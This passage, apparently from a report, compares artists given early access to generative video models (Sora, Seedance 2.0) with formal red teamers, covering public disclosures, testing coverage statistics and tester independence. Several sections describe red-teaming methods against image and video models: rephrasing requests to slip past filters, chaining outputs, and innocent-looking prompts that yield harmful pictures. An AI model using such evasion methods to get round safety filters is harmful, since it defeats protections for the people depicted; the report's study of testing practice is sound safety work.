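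| DALL·E 2, access | From up to 1,000 new people a week to a million invitations | Release | Looser | Weak: OpenAI also had commercial reasons |
| DALL·E 2, face uploads | Ban lifted | Release | Looser | Moderate: specific requests, but from a large beta |
| DALL·E 3, public figures | More refusals, a longer blocklist and a new image filter | Safeguard | Tighter | Fairly strong: detailed figures, but red teamers found the problem too |
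| DALL·E 3, bias | New instructions for rewriting prompts | Safeguard | Tighter | Moderate: the trial confirmed a known bias |
| Sora, watermark | Clean downloads for paying users | Safeguard | Looser | Strong: OpenAI credited a specific complaint from artists |
| Sora, sensitive subjects | More latitude, to an unknown extent | Safeguard | Looser | Moderate: clear credit, unclear change |
| Sora, blocklists and other limits | Unspecified additions | Safeguard | Tighter | Weak: no term or subject named |
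| Sora, uploads of real people | Limited to a pilot | Release | Tighter than artists wanted | Weak: OpenAI cited the risk of abuse |
| Sora 2, rollout | Limited invitations and restricted uploads | Release | Tighter | None: the system card doesn't mention artists |
| Genie 3 to Project Genie | Shorter sessions and fewer features, but many more users | Release | Mixed | None: Google credits no restriction to testers |
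| Voice Engine | About 10 developers instead of up to 100 | Release | Tighter | Weak for testers: the advice came from a wider group |

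## What happens when testers go public

When a tester publishes a finding, outsiders can look at the evidence and see how long the lab takes to respond. This is rare. Companies tightly control feedback from early testers, and the public seldom hears harsh criticism, according to a Washington Post report cited in Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024).

Two well-known cases ended very differently. In February 2026 a Chinese video creator showed that ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 could imitate his voice from a photograph, and ByteDance restricted the feature the same day. In November 2024 a group of artists let the public use Sora to protest how OpenAI was treating its testers. OpenAI cut off access within hours and, in its reply, did not offer to change the program's terms.

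### A voice from a photograph

Pan Tianhong, known online as Tim, founded the Chinese film and video channel MediaStorm. His review of Seedance 2.0 was partly admiring. He noted that the model kept changing the camera angle in fight scenes, much as a human director would, and predicted that AI would end traditional film production.

He also described being alarmed by a test in which he uploaded a picture of his face, with no prompt or voice recording, and the model gave him a voice very like his own. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quoted him as saying, "The AI still knew what voice belonged to that face." The model also recreated his office and showed him from behind, using a single photo, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*.

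| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 7 February | Some users get Seedance 2.0 on ByteDance's Jimeng platform |
| Monday 9 February | Pan posts his video; Jimeng bars photos and videos of real people as references |
| Thursday 12 February | ByteDance officially launches the model |
| By 16 February | ByteDance promises more safeguards after legal letters from Disney and Paramount Skydance |
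| 16 March | News emerges that ByteDance has paused the global release |

The sources disagree about what kind of test was running when Pan posted his video. Sixth Tone calls it "open testing", the technology news site TechNode says the model was still in internal testing, and CGTN treats that Monday as the release date. They may all be describing the same arrangement, in which some Jimeng users got the model a few days before the formal launch. None of the three explains how Pan got access. He may have been a trusted tester or just an early customer, but he evidently felt free to publish what he found.

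### ByteDance's response

On the Monday, Jimeng's operators announced "urgent changes based on user feedback", in TechNode's translation. Users could no longer give the model realistic photos or videos of people to work from. Jimeng and Doubao, another ByteDance app, also added a live check that required users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital version of themselves. When ByteDance launched the model that Thursday, it said in *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) that anyone using a real person's portrait needed identity verification or prior legal authorization.

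The evidence that Pan caused the ban is good. The ban came within hours of his video and applied to the exact feature he had used. But the announcement credited users in general, and others may have complained too. The evidence that he caused the identity check is weaker. ByteDance is unlikely to have built a live verification system for two apps in a day, so it had probably been working on one already. It also had an obvious precedent, since OpenAI had restricted uploads of real people in Sora 2 the year before.

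Such a quick fix can also block legitimate work. TechNode's translation of the rule covers "real-human-like" pictures, which would include photorealistic images of invented people. A filmmaker might therefore have been unable to use an imaginary lead actor they had designed. Sixth Tone describes a narrower rule that blocked celebrities' faces and let users appear in their own videos after verifying their identity. The launch terms were closer to Sixth Tone's version, so ByteDance may have started with a broad ban and then made exceptions.

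ByteDance kept the restriction after the week of the launch and still blocked input images containing real faces when it brought the model to its video editor, CapCut, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

### Where the voice came from

The model may have inferred Pan's voice from his face. A face gives clues to a person's sex, age and build, which all affect the voice, so a model trained on enough footage of people talking could learn to match faces with plausible voices. But those clues are better for ruling voices out than for picking the right one, since even two brothers who look alike can have different accents.

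It is also possible that ByteDance trained the model on Pan's videos. He runs a video channel with plenty of footage of him speaking, so the model could have learned his face and voice together. The office supports this explanation, because the model couldn't have inferred what it looks like from his face, though this evidence would be weaker if the photo he uploaded showed part of the room.

Training on his videos seems the likelier explanation, but outsiders can't confirm it. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists the training data among the details ByteDance hasn't disclosed, and CGTN, Sixth Tone and TechNode don't report any explanation from the company. They also don't mention how many clips Pan made or whether anyone measured how similar the voices were. Some of the resemblance could be coincidence, if the model gave him a typical presenter's voice and he has one.

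The two explanations imply different risks. If the model can infer a voice from any face, someone could use a photograph of a neighbor to produce a fair imitation of the neighbor's voice, even if the neighbor has never put it online. Blocking photographs would remove most of that danger. If the model instead memorized Pan's voice, people with a lot of footage online would be most at risk. Blocking photographs might not be enough to protect them, because a prompt that named or described a famous presenter could still reproduce the presenter's voice.

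ByteDance could test which explanation is right by uploading photos of, say, twenty people who have never appeared in a public video and twenty who have appeared in hundreds. Listeners would try to match the generated voices to recordings of the people's real voices. If they succeeded only with the second group, the voices probably came from the training data.

Outsiders could have run the same test on the Monday morning, but the new safeguard made it much harder. Users who pass the live check have given the app a recording of their voice, so a good imitation of that voice no longer shows what the model could do from the face alone. ByteDance was still right to act quickly, since the feature could have helped people impersonate others. It could have made up for some of the lost outside testing by publishing its own explanation or letting a few researchers investigate.

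### The copyright dispute that followed

ByteDance's later troubles with Seedance 2.0 had a different cause. After the launch, users shared videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants, and Disney and Paramount Skydance sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop the alleged infringement. The company then promised safeguards against copyrighted characters and celebrity deepfakes, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026).

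A month later, sources close to ByteDance confirmed that it had suspended the model's global release, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026). Caixin linked the decision to copyright and pressure from studios and unions. Pan should not get credit for the pause, because his demonstration concerned likeness misuse, and ByteDance had dealt with that before the official launch. He may have contributed indirectly by making the model famous.

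### The Sora leak

The artists who went public about Sora shared access to the model but did not reveal a fault in it. On Tuesday 26 November 2024 they put up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could enter a prompt and get a video of up to ten seconds. The page only passed visitors' requests to OpenAI through the artists' own access, though news reports called it a leak. Goldman pointed out that a leak of the model's code and weights (the learned numbers that determine what it generates) would have been far worse. OpenAI could switch off the artists' access, but it could not have recalled leaked code or weights.

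OpenAI shut off access to Sora after about three hours. By then visitors had made 217 videos, according to the artist Jake Elwes, who helped organize the protest and described it in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024). TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* dates the shutdown to Wednesday morning, but Goldman had already reported it on Tuesday.

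In the open letter accompanying the page, the artists complained of unpaid labor, art washing and OpenAI's control over what they could share. Their demands were fairly general. They wanted OpenAI to become "more open, more artist friendly" and to support the arts "beyond PR stunts", and they asked companies making such tools to pay artists fairly. They also urged other artists to use open-source video generators such as CogVideoX and Mochi 1, or to train models on their own data.

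*Dear Corporate AI Overlords* doesn't describe any specific harmful output. The closest it comes is an unexplained remark that the artists disagreed with "how the tool is shaping up". It therefore gave OpenAI no fault to reproduce or safeguard to fix. The letter is good evidence of how some testers felt about the program, but not of whether Sora was safe.

It is also unclear how many testers agreed with the protest. Gizmodo counted 16 artists as authors, or about 5% of the roughly 300 people with access. André Allen Anjos, a musician who records as RAC, also had access but didn't join. Tech.co reported that he said most of the artists were "excited about being involved", but that a nondisclosure agreement limited what he could add. Such agreements make it harder to judge what testers think, since they can silence contented testers as well as angry ones.

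### OpenAI's reply and the release

OpenAI defended the program as voluntary and offered no wages. It told Goldman it had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this". The pause would also have stopped the work of any other artist who was documenting a fault that Tuesday.

OpenAI released Sora to the public on 9 December, 13 days after the leak. The protest probably didn't speed up the release, because The Decoder had mentioned reports of an imminent faster version on the day of the leak. On release day OpenAI also published *Minne Atairu & Sora* (2024), about an artist who used the model to challenge patriarchal imagery. The protesters had complained about this kind of publicity. The system card, published the same day, has a section on early artist access that doesn't mention the protest.

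There is little evidence on whether OpenAI later changed its terms for artists. In their later accounts, the signatories don't mention an offer of pay or a looser rule on sharing. Sora's release also made the question less pressing, because paying customers no longer needed a place in the program to use it. OpenAI was still presenting "Sora Alpha Artists" at an event in March 2025.

### What the signatories said later

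Elwes's account, dated the day of Sora's release, shows that the protesters knew they were giving up their access and probably any future work with OpenAI. Elwes defended the leak by asking why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if theirs wasn't off limits to OpenAI. This argument is about fairness and would apply equally to a perfectly safe model.

Elwes also described the program as "safety taped" and full of legal and creative limits. This suggests that at least some of the protesters found Sora too restricted, a complaint OpenAI also reported hearing from its early users. But Elwes gave no example of a blocked prompt, so it isn't clear whether the filters blocked prompts they should have allowed.

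Maribeth Rauh, a research engineer who had worked on the risks of generative AI for more than three years at Google DeepMind, came closest to criticizing Sora's safety. Rauh blamed the weaknesses of current safeguards on a lack of long-term investment. Rauh said that small safety teams spend their time "firefighting" and follow policies driven by legal and publicity concerns, and that the resulting safeguards can hurt the marginalized people they are meant to protect. The comedians and queer artists who tested other models had given examples of this. Rauh was criticizing the whole industry, though, and reported no finding about Sora.

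Rauh wanted labs to work more closely with artists and to pay them, as they pay crowd workers for red teaming. The artist collective CROSSLUCID asked for much more: full openness about training data and model designs, paid contracts with credit, a stake in the tools that artists help to build, and a real say in decisions. It wanted artists to boycott companies until they met these demands. A lab could pay artists out of its existing budget, but meeting CROSSLUCID's demands would also require it to share control of the product.

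Not every artist sympathized. Boucher (2024) asked why the testers had signed up, since publicity was obviously part of the deal. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of art washing, but less so to the complaint about pay. Boucher agreed that companies should find ways to pay artists and listen to their feedback instead of banning them. Boucher also assumed that the artists knew what they were joining. If OpenAI promised them a part in red teaming, as they claimed, they had some reason to expect more than a publicity campaign.

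### What going public achieves

Pan got a result within hours, probably because his finding was easy to understand and had an obvious fix. Jimeng didn't have to retrain the model to stop accepting pictures of people. The Sora artists asked OpenAI to spend money and give up some control, which an engineer couldn't do by changing a setting.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI likewise tightened Sora 2's rules on likenesses in response to complaints from Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had acted on videos of public figures such as Mister Rogers only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union. The advocacy group Public Citizen then demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2 altogether, but OpenAI kept it running until the following spring.

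Pressure also depends on who is complaining. Pan's video quickly drew millions of views, and the studios had lawyers. An illustrator with 200 followers could post the same discovery and get no response. Her best chance would then be the lab's own reporting channel.

Publicity also leaves a record that outsiders can use. In Pan's case, the record includes a description of the fault, a date, an announcement from the company and coverage by several news organizations. Most of the changes that labs attribute to early users are much less well documented. For example, OpenAI credited users' reports for DALL·E 2's diversity measure but didn't show any of them. Even the record of Pan's test shows only that the fault occurred, not how often or why.

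### The costs

A public demonstration can teach people how to cause the harm. Anyone with access and a photograph could copy Pan's method without any skill. ByteDance blocked it so quickly that there was little time for abuse, and the news coverage of his test doesn't mention any. If the company had taken a month, his video would have served as instructions for impersonating people in the meantime.

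The Sora leak carried a different risk because the artists opened the product to unvetted strangers while OpenAI's outside red teamers were still testing it and its safeguards. OpenAI's filters may still have applied, since the videos came from its own servers, but the artists didn't discuss this in their letter or warn visitors about misuse. TheWrap singled out a clip of a drug-fueled techno club, which isn't very alarming, but 217 videos are far too few to show that the model was safe.

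Testers who go public may also lose the access they need to find more problems. The Sora artists gave up their access knowingly, and Tech.co noted that breaking a nondisclosure agreement could lead to a legal dispute. The group declined to answer when Artnet asked whether they feared repercussions. Nothing in the coverage suggests that ByteDance punished Pan, whose video also served as effective advertising. By the official launch, the topic had more than 70 million views on the social network Weibo.

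Perhaps the most important drawback of publicity is that it favors striking demonstrations. A stranger speaking in your voice makes a better video than a filter that refuses one legitimate prompt in five, or a detective who looks too young in 11 clips out of 40, even though these last two faults may affect more people. If labs mainly fixed what spread online, they would neglect faults that only show up when someone counts how often they occur.

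A tester can avoid some of these problems by telling the lab first and publishing after it has had time to respond, as security researchers often do. With Seedance 2.0, a private report on the Monday would have given ByteDance three days to respond before the official launch, and the company might have launched without a fix. The Sora artists had less choice because, by their account, OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it.

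## Coverage compared with formal red teaming

Publicity helps only with faults somebody has already noticed. Before a release, a lab depends on what its testers happen to cover. Sora is the best case for comparing artists with red teamers because OpenAI published figures for both groups in the same system card.

### Two groups testing Sora

| | Artists | External red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 300 | 20 named individuals, plus an unknown number at the data company Scale AI |
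| Countries | More than 60 | Nine |
| Period | About nine months, up to December 2024 | September to December 2024, after earlier tests |
| Volume | More than 500,000 requests | More than 15,000 generations |

By these figures, the artists used Sora about 33 times as much as the red teamers. The comparison is inexact because one figure counts requests and the other counts videos, and a blocked request produces no video. OpenAI also gave no figure for the earlier red teaming, which took place in early 2024 on a model without production safeguards. But the artists almost certainly made far more requests than the red teamers.

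The red teamers worked through a list of harms, trying to get sexual content, gore, self-harm, illegal content and disinformation out of the model with both plain and disguised requests. They uploaded pictures and videos, including some of public figures, and tried Sora's editing tools separately and together to see whether these could produce forbidden material.

Over many attempts, the red teamers learned which words set off the filters and how to rephrase their requests to avoid them. They then used the most worrying video they had made as the starting point for the next one, which led to content that no single prompt would have produced. They also found that users could turn a harmless upload into something sexual, violent or deceptive, and that OpenAI needed stronger filters to prevent this.

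OpenAI says the red teamers' work led to new layers of safeguards, better safety tests and adjustments to its filters and blocklists. It says the artists' feedback led to the watermark decision, showed that artists needed more latitude, and helped it identify areas that needed tighter limits, though it doesn't name those areas. The system card describes specific harmful behavior that red teamers found, but none that artists found. The artists may have reported harmful behavior that OpenAI left out, or OpenAI may have treated their reports mainly as product feedback.

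Neither group's work eliminated Sora's stereotypes. The red teamers gave OpenAI their impressions of bias, and the company listed body image and demographic representation among the problems it still had to work on. In March 2025, three months after the release, WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* reported on a review of hundreds of AI-generated videos. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, Sora was more likely to show CEOs and professors as men, and flight attendants and childcare workers as women. It also portrayed disabled people and people with larger bodies in limited or stereotyped ways.

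WIRED used 250 prompts, one-sixtieth of the red teamers' total. It needed so few because it was looking specifically for problems with representation. OpenAI already knew that Sora had these problems, so more testing by either group might not have changed the result.

### Why volume misleads

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of requests. The chance that one request doesn't trigger it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n requests triggers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

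The table applies this formula to a fault that affects 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests. **The rates are invented** because OpenAI hasn't published how often Sora's faults occurred or how often artists reported them.

| Event | Chance per try | Tries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| An artist meets the fault | 1 in 100,000 | 500,000 | About 99% |
| A red teamer meets it using ordinary prompts | 1 in 100,000 | 15,000 | About 14% |
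| A red teamer meets it using prompts that trigger it 100 times as often | 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | Almost 100% |
| An artist reports it, if artists report 1 in 50 sightings | 1 in 5 million | 500,000 | About 10% |

If both groups used the same prompts, the artists would be much more likely to encounter the fault. But red teamers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, which can more than make up for their smaller numbers. The artists would encounter the fault about five times on average, but if they report only one in 50 encounters, the lab will probably never hear of it. The lab could still find the fault in its usage logs, but only if it knows what to look for.

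The advantage of targeted prompts depends on the type of harm. A red teamer's prompts might be less useful than an artist's for finding over-refusal, because only legitimate requests can reveal it.

The formula also assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to trigger the fault, but real prompts are neither. The two Sora artists who made 900 or more clips for one short film presumably kept returning to the same characters and settings, so their clips covered a much narrower range of content than 900 clips by different people would have.

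A group of artists can be much less likely to find a fault if it appears only in one kind of scene, even if its overall frequency is the same. Suppose a fault appears only in hospital scenes. One artist in 500 is making a film set in a hospital, and one in 200 of that artist's requests triggers the fault, so the overall frequency is 1 in 100,000. A group of 300 artists has only about a 45% chance of including anyone making such a film. If nobody is, half a million requests for other scenes won't reveal the fault.

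*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) handles part of this problem by giving each prompt its own chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ is the chance for the first prompt, and so on. Much of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high chances. Red teamers try to find those prompts, while artists find them only if their work happens to lead there.

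OpenAI also kept changing Sora during the tests, so some of the half million requests probably went to a version that the public never got. After the leak on 26 November, the company paused the artists' access, but red teaming continued into December. If OpenAI changed a filter in the last days before the release, the red teamers may have been the only outsiders who could test it.

### Estimating what testers have missed

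If testers keep finding new faults, there are probably more to come. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates the share of future encounters with faults that will involve one nobody has seen. It divides the number of faults that testers met exactly once by the total number of encounters with faults. If artists ran into faults 2,000 times, and 40 of those faults came up only once, the estimate would be 2%.

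The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's smallest simulated samples, with 25 encounters each, it was below the true figure almost half the time. The method also needs a count of every encounter. A lab might be able to get that from its usage logs, but outsiders can't get it from the few findings in a system card.

A bigger problem is that artists are not a random sample of future users. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a correction for testers whose tasks differ from the public's. But the lab has to know how common each kind of task is in both groups, and the correction fails for tasks that the testers never try. Fraud is one example, because making short films does not show how well a model would help someone fake a kidnapping.

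In a test on records of AI coding sessions, Li and colleagues' method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A lab releasing a video model to millions of people would want that chance to be much lower.

### A contest for innocent-looking prompts

Adversarial Nibbler was a public contest that fell somewhere between early access and red teaming. In its first round, from July to October 2023, participants searched for innocent-looking prompts that made DALL·E 2 or Stable Diffusion produce harmful pictures. For example, a prompt for a sleeping horse covered in ketchup might produce a picture of a horse that looks dead.

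*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports that 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted results. For about half of the 1,518 submissions, the participant selected "no concrete attack used", an option for cases where it was unclear why the model had failed. People can therefore find harmful output without a clever trick, although these participants were looking for it and most artists are not.

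The totals don't show how uneven participation was. One enthusiast tried about 7,161 prompts and made 37% of the submissions, while the median participant tried seven. Website statistics suggest that over 70% of participants were in North America or Europe and almost none were in Africa. Thousands more prompts from the same enthusiast would have raised the totals without adding much coverage.

Five professional raters then checked each submission. Participants had labeled 821 submissions as sexually explicit, and a majority of raters applied that label to 769. Participants had labeled 407 as containing stereotypes and bias, and a majority of raters applied that label to 3.

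Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences affect what they see as a stereotype. The contest also collected single images, which rarely show a stereotype, and its dataset doesn't cover harms visible only in the overall distribution of images. In either case, a lab that relied on majority votes would have thrown out nearly all the reports of bias, one of the harms that creative users are best at noticing.

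The contest also shows why a lab can't rely only on automatic checks, which rated as safe about 14% of the images that the human raters had classed as unsafe. Newer filters may do better, but if an artist discards a disturbing image without reporting it, the lab may lose its only evidence that the filter missed something.

### Instructions and automation

Red teamers' coverage depends on what the lab asks them to do. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions only told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. They concluded that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". OpenAI's Sora card lists the categories its red teamers tested but doesn't include their instructions, so readers can't tell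 how much freedom the testers had.

Feffer and colleagues also had an AI attacker make 22,500 attacks on five language models, varying only the instructions. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Including examples also raised the success rate, while including explicit definitions of harm lowered it. But the experiment measured only how often attacks succeeded, so it doesn't show which instructions would uncover the widest range of harms. Artists have no list of risks to follow, which helps when a fault is one that nobody anticipated.

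Several research groups have tried to get wider coverage by combining people with software. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 prompts from the Nibbler contest and had four language models write variations. The models produced 27,650 new prompts in about 12 hours. These mentioned 535 different places, compared with 58 in the originals.

The paper argues that language models working without human examples succeed mostly at producing nudity and miss broader harms. Its figures support this only weakly. On the one automatic measure that also covered violence and hate, the full method produced harmful images 11.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the version without human examples. The increase in place names is better evidence of variety, at least in the prompts, but software judged the resulting pictures. A language model can easily add Lagos to a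 prompt about a wedding, but judging the picture still takes someone who knows what a wedding in Lagos looks like.

Software can also imitate different kinds of testers. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite prompts as a particular character, such as a yoga instructor or a political strategist. The rewritten prompts were more successful at attacking other language models than prompts from a leading automated method, though the size of the gain depended on the persona. They acknowledge that such personas only approximate real people's perspectives, so they also built a version in which human testers write their own personas. Eleven industry practitioners tried this version and found the results useful.

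Software can now search for innocent-looking prompts too. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a system that examines both the prompt and the picture, so it can detect harm that isn't visible in the words. Artists' advantage over software is therefore likely to shrink for harms that a machine can recognize, but it should last longer where the judgment depends on knowing a culture or having a particular film in mind.

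### The limits of a fixed group

The most direct evidence on dividing the work between people and AI comes from *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 71 university students, most of whom had never done red teaming, to find failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes working with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports.

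With the agents' help, the average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and students tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. But the group as a whole had already tried every kind of attack and targeted every type of failure without help, so the agents only spread known ideas to more students.

Some of the rise in success may not be real, because the students decided whether their own attacks had worked. When the AI flagged a failure, the students chose the same category as the AI 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Six students also said that the suggested attacks had narrowed their thinking. If a lab gave artists a similar assistant, it might get more reports but fewer of the unexpected observations it recruited them for.

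Park and colleagues also point out that no fixed pool of auditors can cover everything people might ask of a generative model, or keep up as the model changes. This applies to 300 artists as well as 20 red teamers. Another nine months with the same artists would have given OpenAI many more requests but probably few new kinds of expertise. Replacing some of the artists with nurses, teachers or wedding photographers would have added more new kinds of expertise.

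### Who is likelier to find what

The table combines this evidence with the studies of queer artists, comedians and writers. The entries are judgments about which group is more likely to find a harm, and a lab could change several of them by giving its red teamers different instructions.

| Harm | Likelier to find it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Artists | They make many legitimate requests close to the filters' limits |
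| Stereotypes and erasure | Artists, or a test designed for the purpose | The pattern shows up across many ordinary images |
| Errors about a particular culture | Artists, if the group is diverse | Somebody has to recognize the mistake |
| Sexual or violent content nobody asked for | Both | Artists meet it in ordinary work, and red teamers find out how far it goes |
| Deliberate evasion of filters | Red teamers | They keep rephrasing and build on each success |
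| Misuse of uploads and editing tools | Red teamers | They test combinations an artist has no reason to try |
| Election deception and fraud | Red teamers | The lab can ask for it, though they can't easily measure the effect on victims |
| Sexual abuse of children | Specialist red teamers | The law limits what anyone may test |
| Harm to people depicted | Neither, in most cases | The person harmed isn't using the model |
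| Effects at mass scale | Neither | They don't appear in a small group |

### Where neither group looks

A red teamer can check whether Sora blocks a photograph of a president, but would find it much harder to check whether a face in a crowd scene belongs to a private person, whose name won't be on any blocklist. Only people who know that person could recognize the face, and they probably won't see the video until someone has posted it.

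Uploaded photographs raise a similar problem, because Sora 2 came to rely on users' word that the people in them had consented. SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI moderated the resulting videos more strictly than those made with cameos. A red teamer who uploads a colleague's photograph with permission can test that moderation but can't learn how often real users will lie about consent. To learn more about harm to the people depicted, a lab would have to consult some who don't use the model, such as actors or victims of fake sexual images.

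Teenagers can also fall outside both groups. The campaign group Ekō tested Sora 2 after its release and reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) that teen accounts could generate videos involving school shootings, self-harm and drug abuse. An adult artist would be unlikely to discover that a teen account's protections don't work. A lab could close this gap fairly easily by having adult red teamers use accounts with teen settings.

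Very rare faults are harder to find. If a fault affects one request in 10 million, a group making 500,000 requests has only about a 5% chance of encountering it. If the public then makes 100 million requests, the fault will occur about ten times. A few slightly distorted hands hardly matter, but even one convincing sexual video of a real child is serious.

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such failures in language models. They estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce harmful output, even if it hadn't yet done so. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added prompts, and extended the trend to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But they drew both sets of prompts from the same source. Even a large set of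 artists' prompts would be a poor basis for forecasting what scammers will do.

Some effects at mass scale come from videos that are each acceptable on their own, so no tester could report them as a fault in any one clip. For example, a realistic clip of a flooded street may be fine in a film, but if people post thousands of such clips during a real flood, residents may not know which streets are safe and may start to doubt genuine footage too.

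A lab can look for such effects only once many people are using the model. In its card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote that it had studied "how harms manifest in production", meaning in public use, and had shifted its tests toward the real risk of harmful output. Studying public use may reveal problems that neither artists nor red teamers could have found, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

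## Independence compared with formal red teaming

A lab can truthfully announce that hundreds of artists tried its model before release, even if it chose them all, approved everything they posted and ignored most of what they reported. The announcement's value depends on how independent the testers were as well as on what they tested.

Independence has several parts, and a group of testers can have some without the others. The table compares four groups. "Outside evaluators" are organizations, such as the nonprofit METR, that test a model and reach their own conclusions. "Researchers without permission" test public products without any arrangement with the lab.

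| | Creative testers | Contracted red teamers | Outside evaluators | Researchers without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them? | The lab | The lab or its contractor | Usually the lab, sometimes a regulator | They select themselves |
| Who pays them? | Mostly nobody, though access is free | The lab, but not always in money | The lab, a regulator or their own funders | Their employers or funders, or nobody |
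| Who sets the questions? | The artists, through their own projects | Mainly the lab | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The researchers |
| What access do they get? | The version the lab offers | The version the lab offers, sometimes without safeguards | Often limited, but it can go deeper than the public's | The public product |
| Who decides what they can publish? | The lab, by the Sora artists' account | Usually the lab | It depends on the agreement | The researchers, who may lose their accounts |
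| Who decides what changes? | The lab | The lab | The lab, unless a regulator steps in | The lab |

Labs publish few of their contracts, so these entries describe common arrangements and won't fit every case. Artists are freer than red teamers to choose what they ask a model for, but that doesn't make them any freer to tell the public what they found. Researchers who work without a lab's permission have the most freedom, but they can start only after the model is released, when it may already be doing harm.

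### How independent red teamers are

OpenAI gives independent assessment as one of its four reasons for using external red teamers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts make the results more trustworthy by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Yet in their account, OpenAI makes most of the important decisions. Its teams generally choose the first areas to test, because they know the model best, and the red teamers can then refine or widen the list.

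Formal red teaming can still find unexpected problems. Red teamers testing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built safeguards and tests for the problem, and the public knows about it because OpenAI decided to publish the finding.

OpenAI also has the final say on what a finding means, though red teamers can argue their case. After a campaign, staff check whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. For example, a red teamer might think that Sora should refuse to make a realistic video of a riot, while OpenAI considers it ordinary material for a film.

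The paper is a company's account of its own program, yet it concludes that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", meaning that people outside the lab should help decide how much risk is acceptable. It says red teaming also needs ways to hold companies accountable for the risks that testers discover.

The Sora system card includes a disclaimer, covering both artists and red teamers, that taking part in testing "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI" or of its policies. This protects testers from having their names read as approval, so readers can't treat a long list of testers as evidence that those people thought Sora was safe. OpenAI names 20 red teamers in the card, so outsiders can at least look up their backgrounds and ask them questions, but it thanks the artists only as a group.

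### Pay and working conditions

The difference in pay between artists and red teamers may be smaller than the word "contracted" suggests. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write that AI companies compensate some outside experts in "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars". API credits cover use of a model through the lab's developer platform. Sora's artists were offered much the same. The essay draws on its authors' earlier research, not a new survey, so it doesn't show how common this is. Ahmad and colleagues recommend "fair compensation" but give no rates.

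Testers can depend on a lab for early access as well as for money. Ahmad and colleagues note that red teamers often have research or business interests, and that early access can give them a head start on competitors. They present this as a problem of fairness, but it also gives testers an incentive to stay on good terms with the lab. A filmmaker who hopes to be invited to test the next model has the same incentive.

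Gillespie and colleagues also describe red teaming shifting from company employees to outside vendors, often overseas. A red teamer at such a vendor may depend on an employer that depends on the lab's business. Both relationships discourage her from arguing that the lab has rated a harm too low.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) adds that many red teamers are not full-time employees of the companies whose models they test and may lack benefits that cover mental health care. The work can involve pretending to be an abuser or a white supremacist for hours. Red teamers in earlier interviews reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, although those in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

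These conditions can also change who does the testing. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with people about red teaming in their organizations. One interviewee described a team where men uncomfortable with the material left or moved to other work, and managers replaced them with women until women did all the testing for AI pornography. This is one person's account of one team, but if it is typical, a lab's choice of testers depends partly on who finds it hardest to refuse.

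### Why labs want confidentiality

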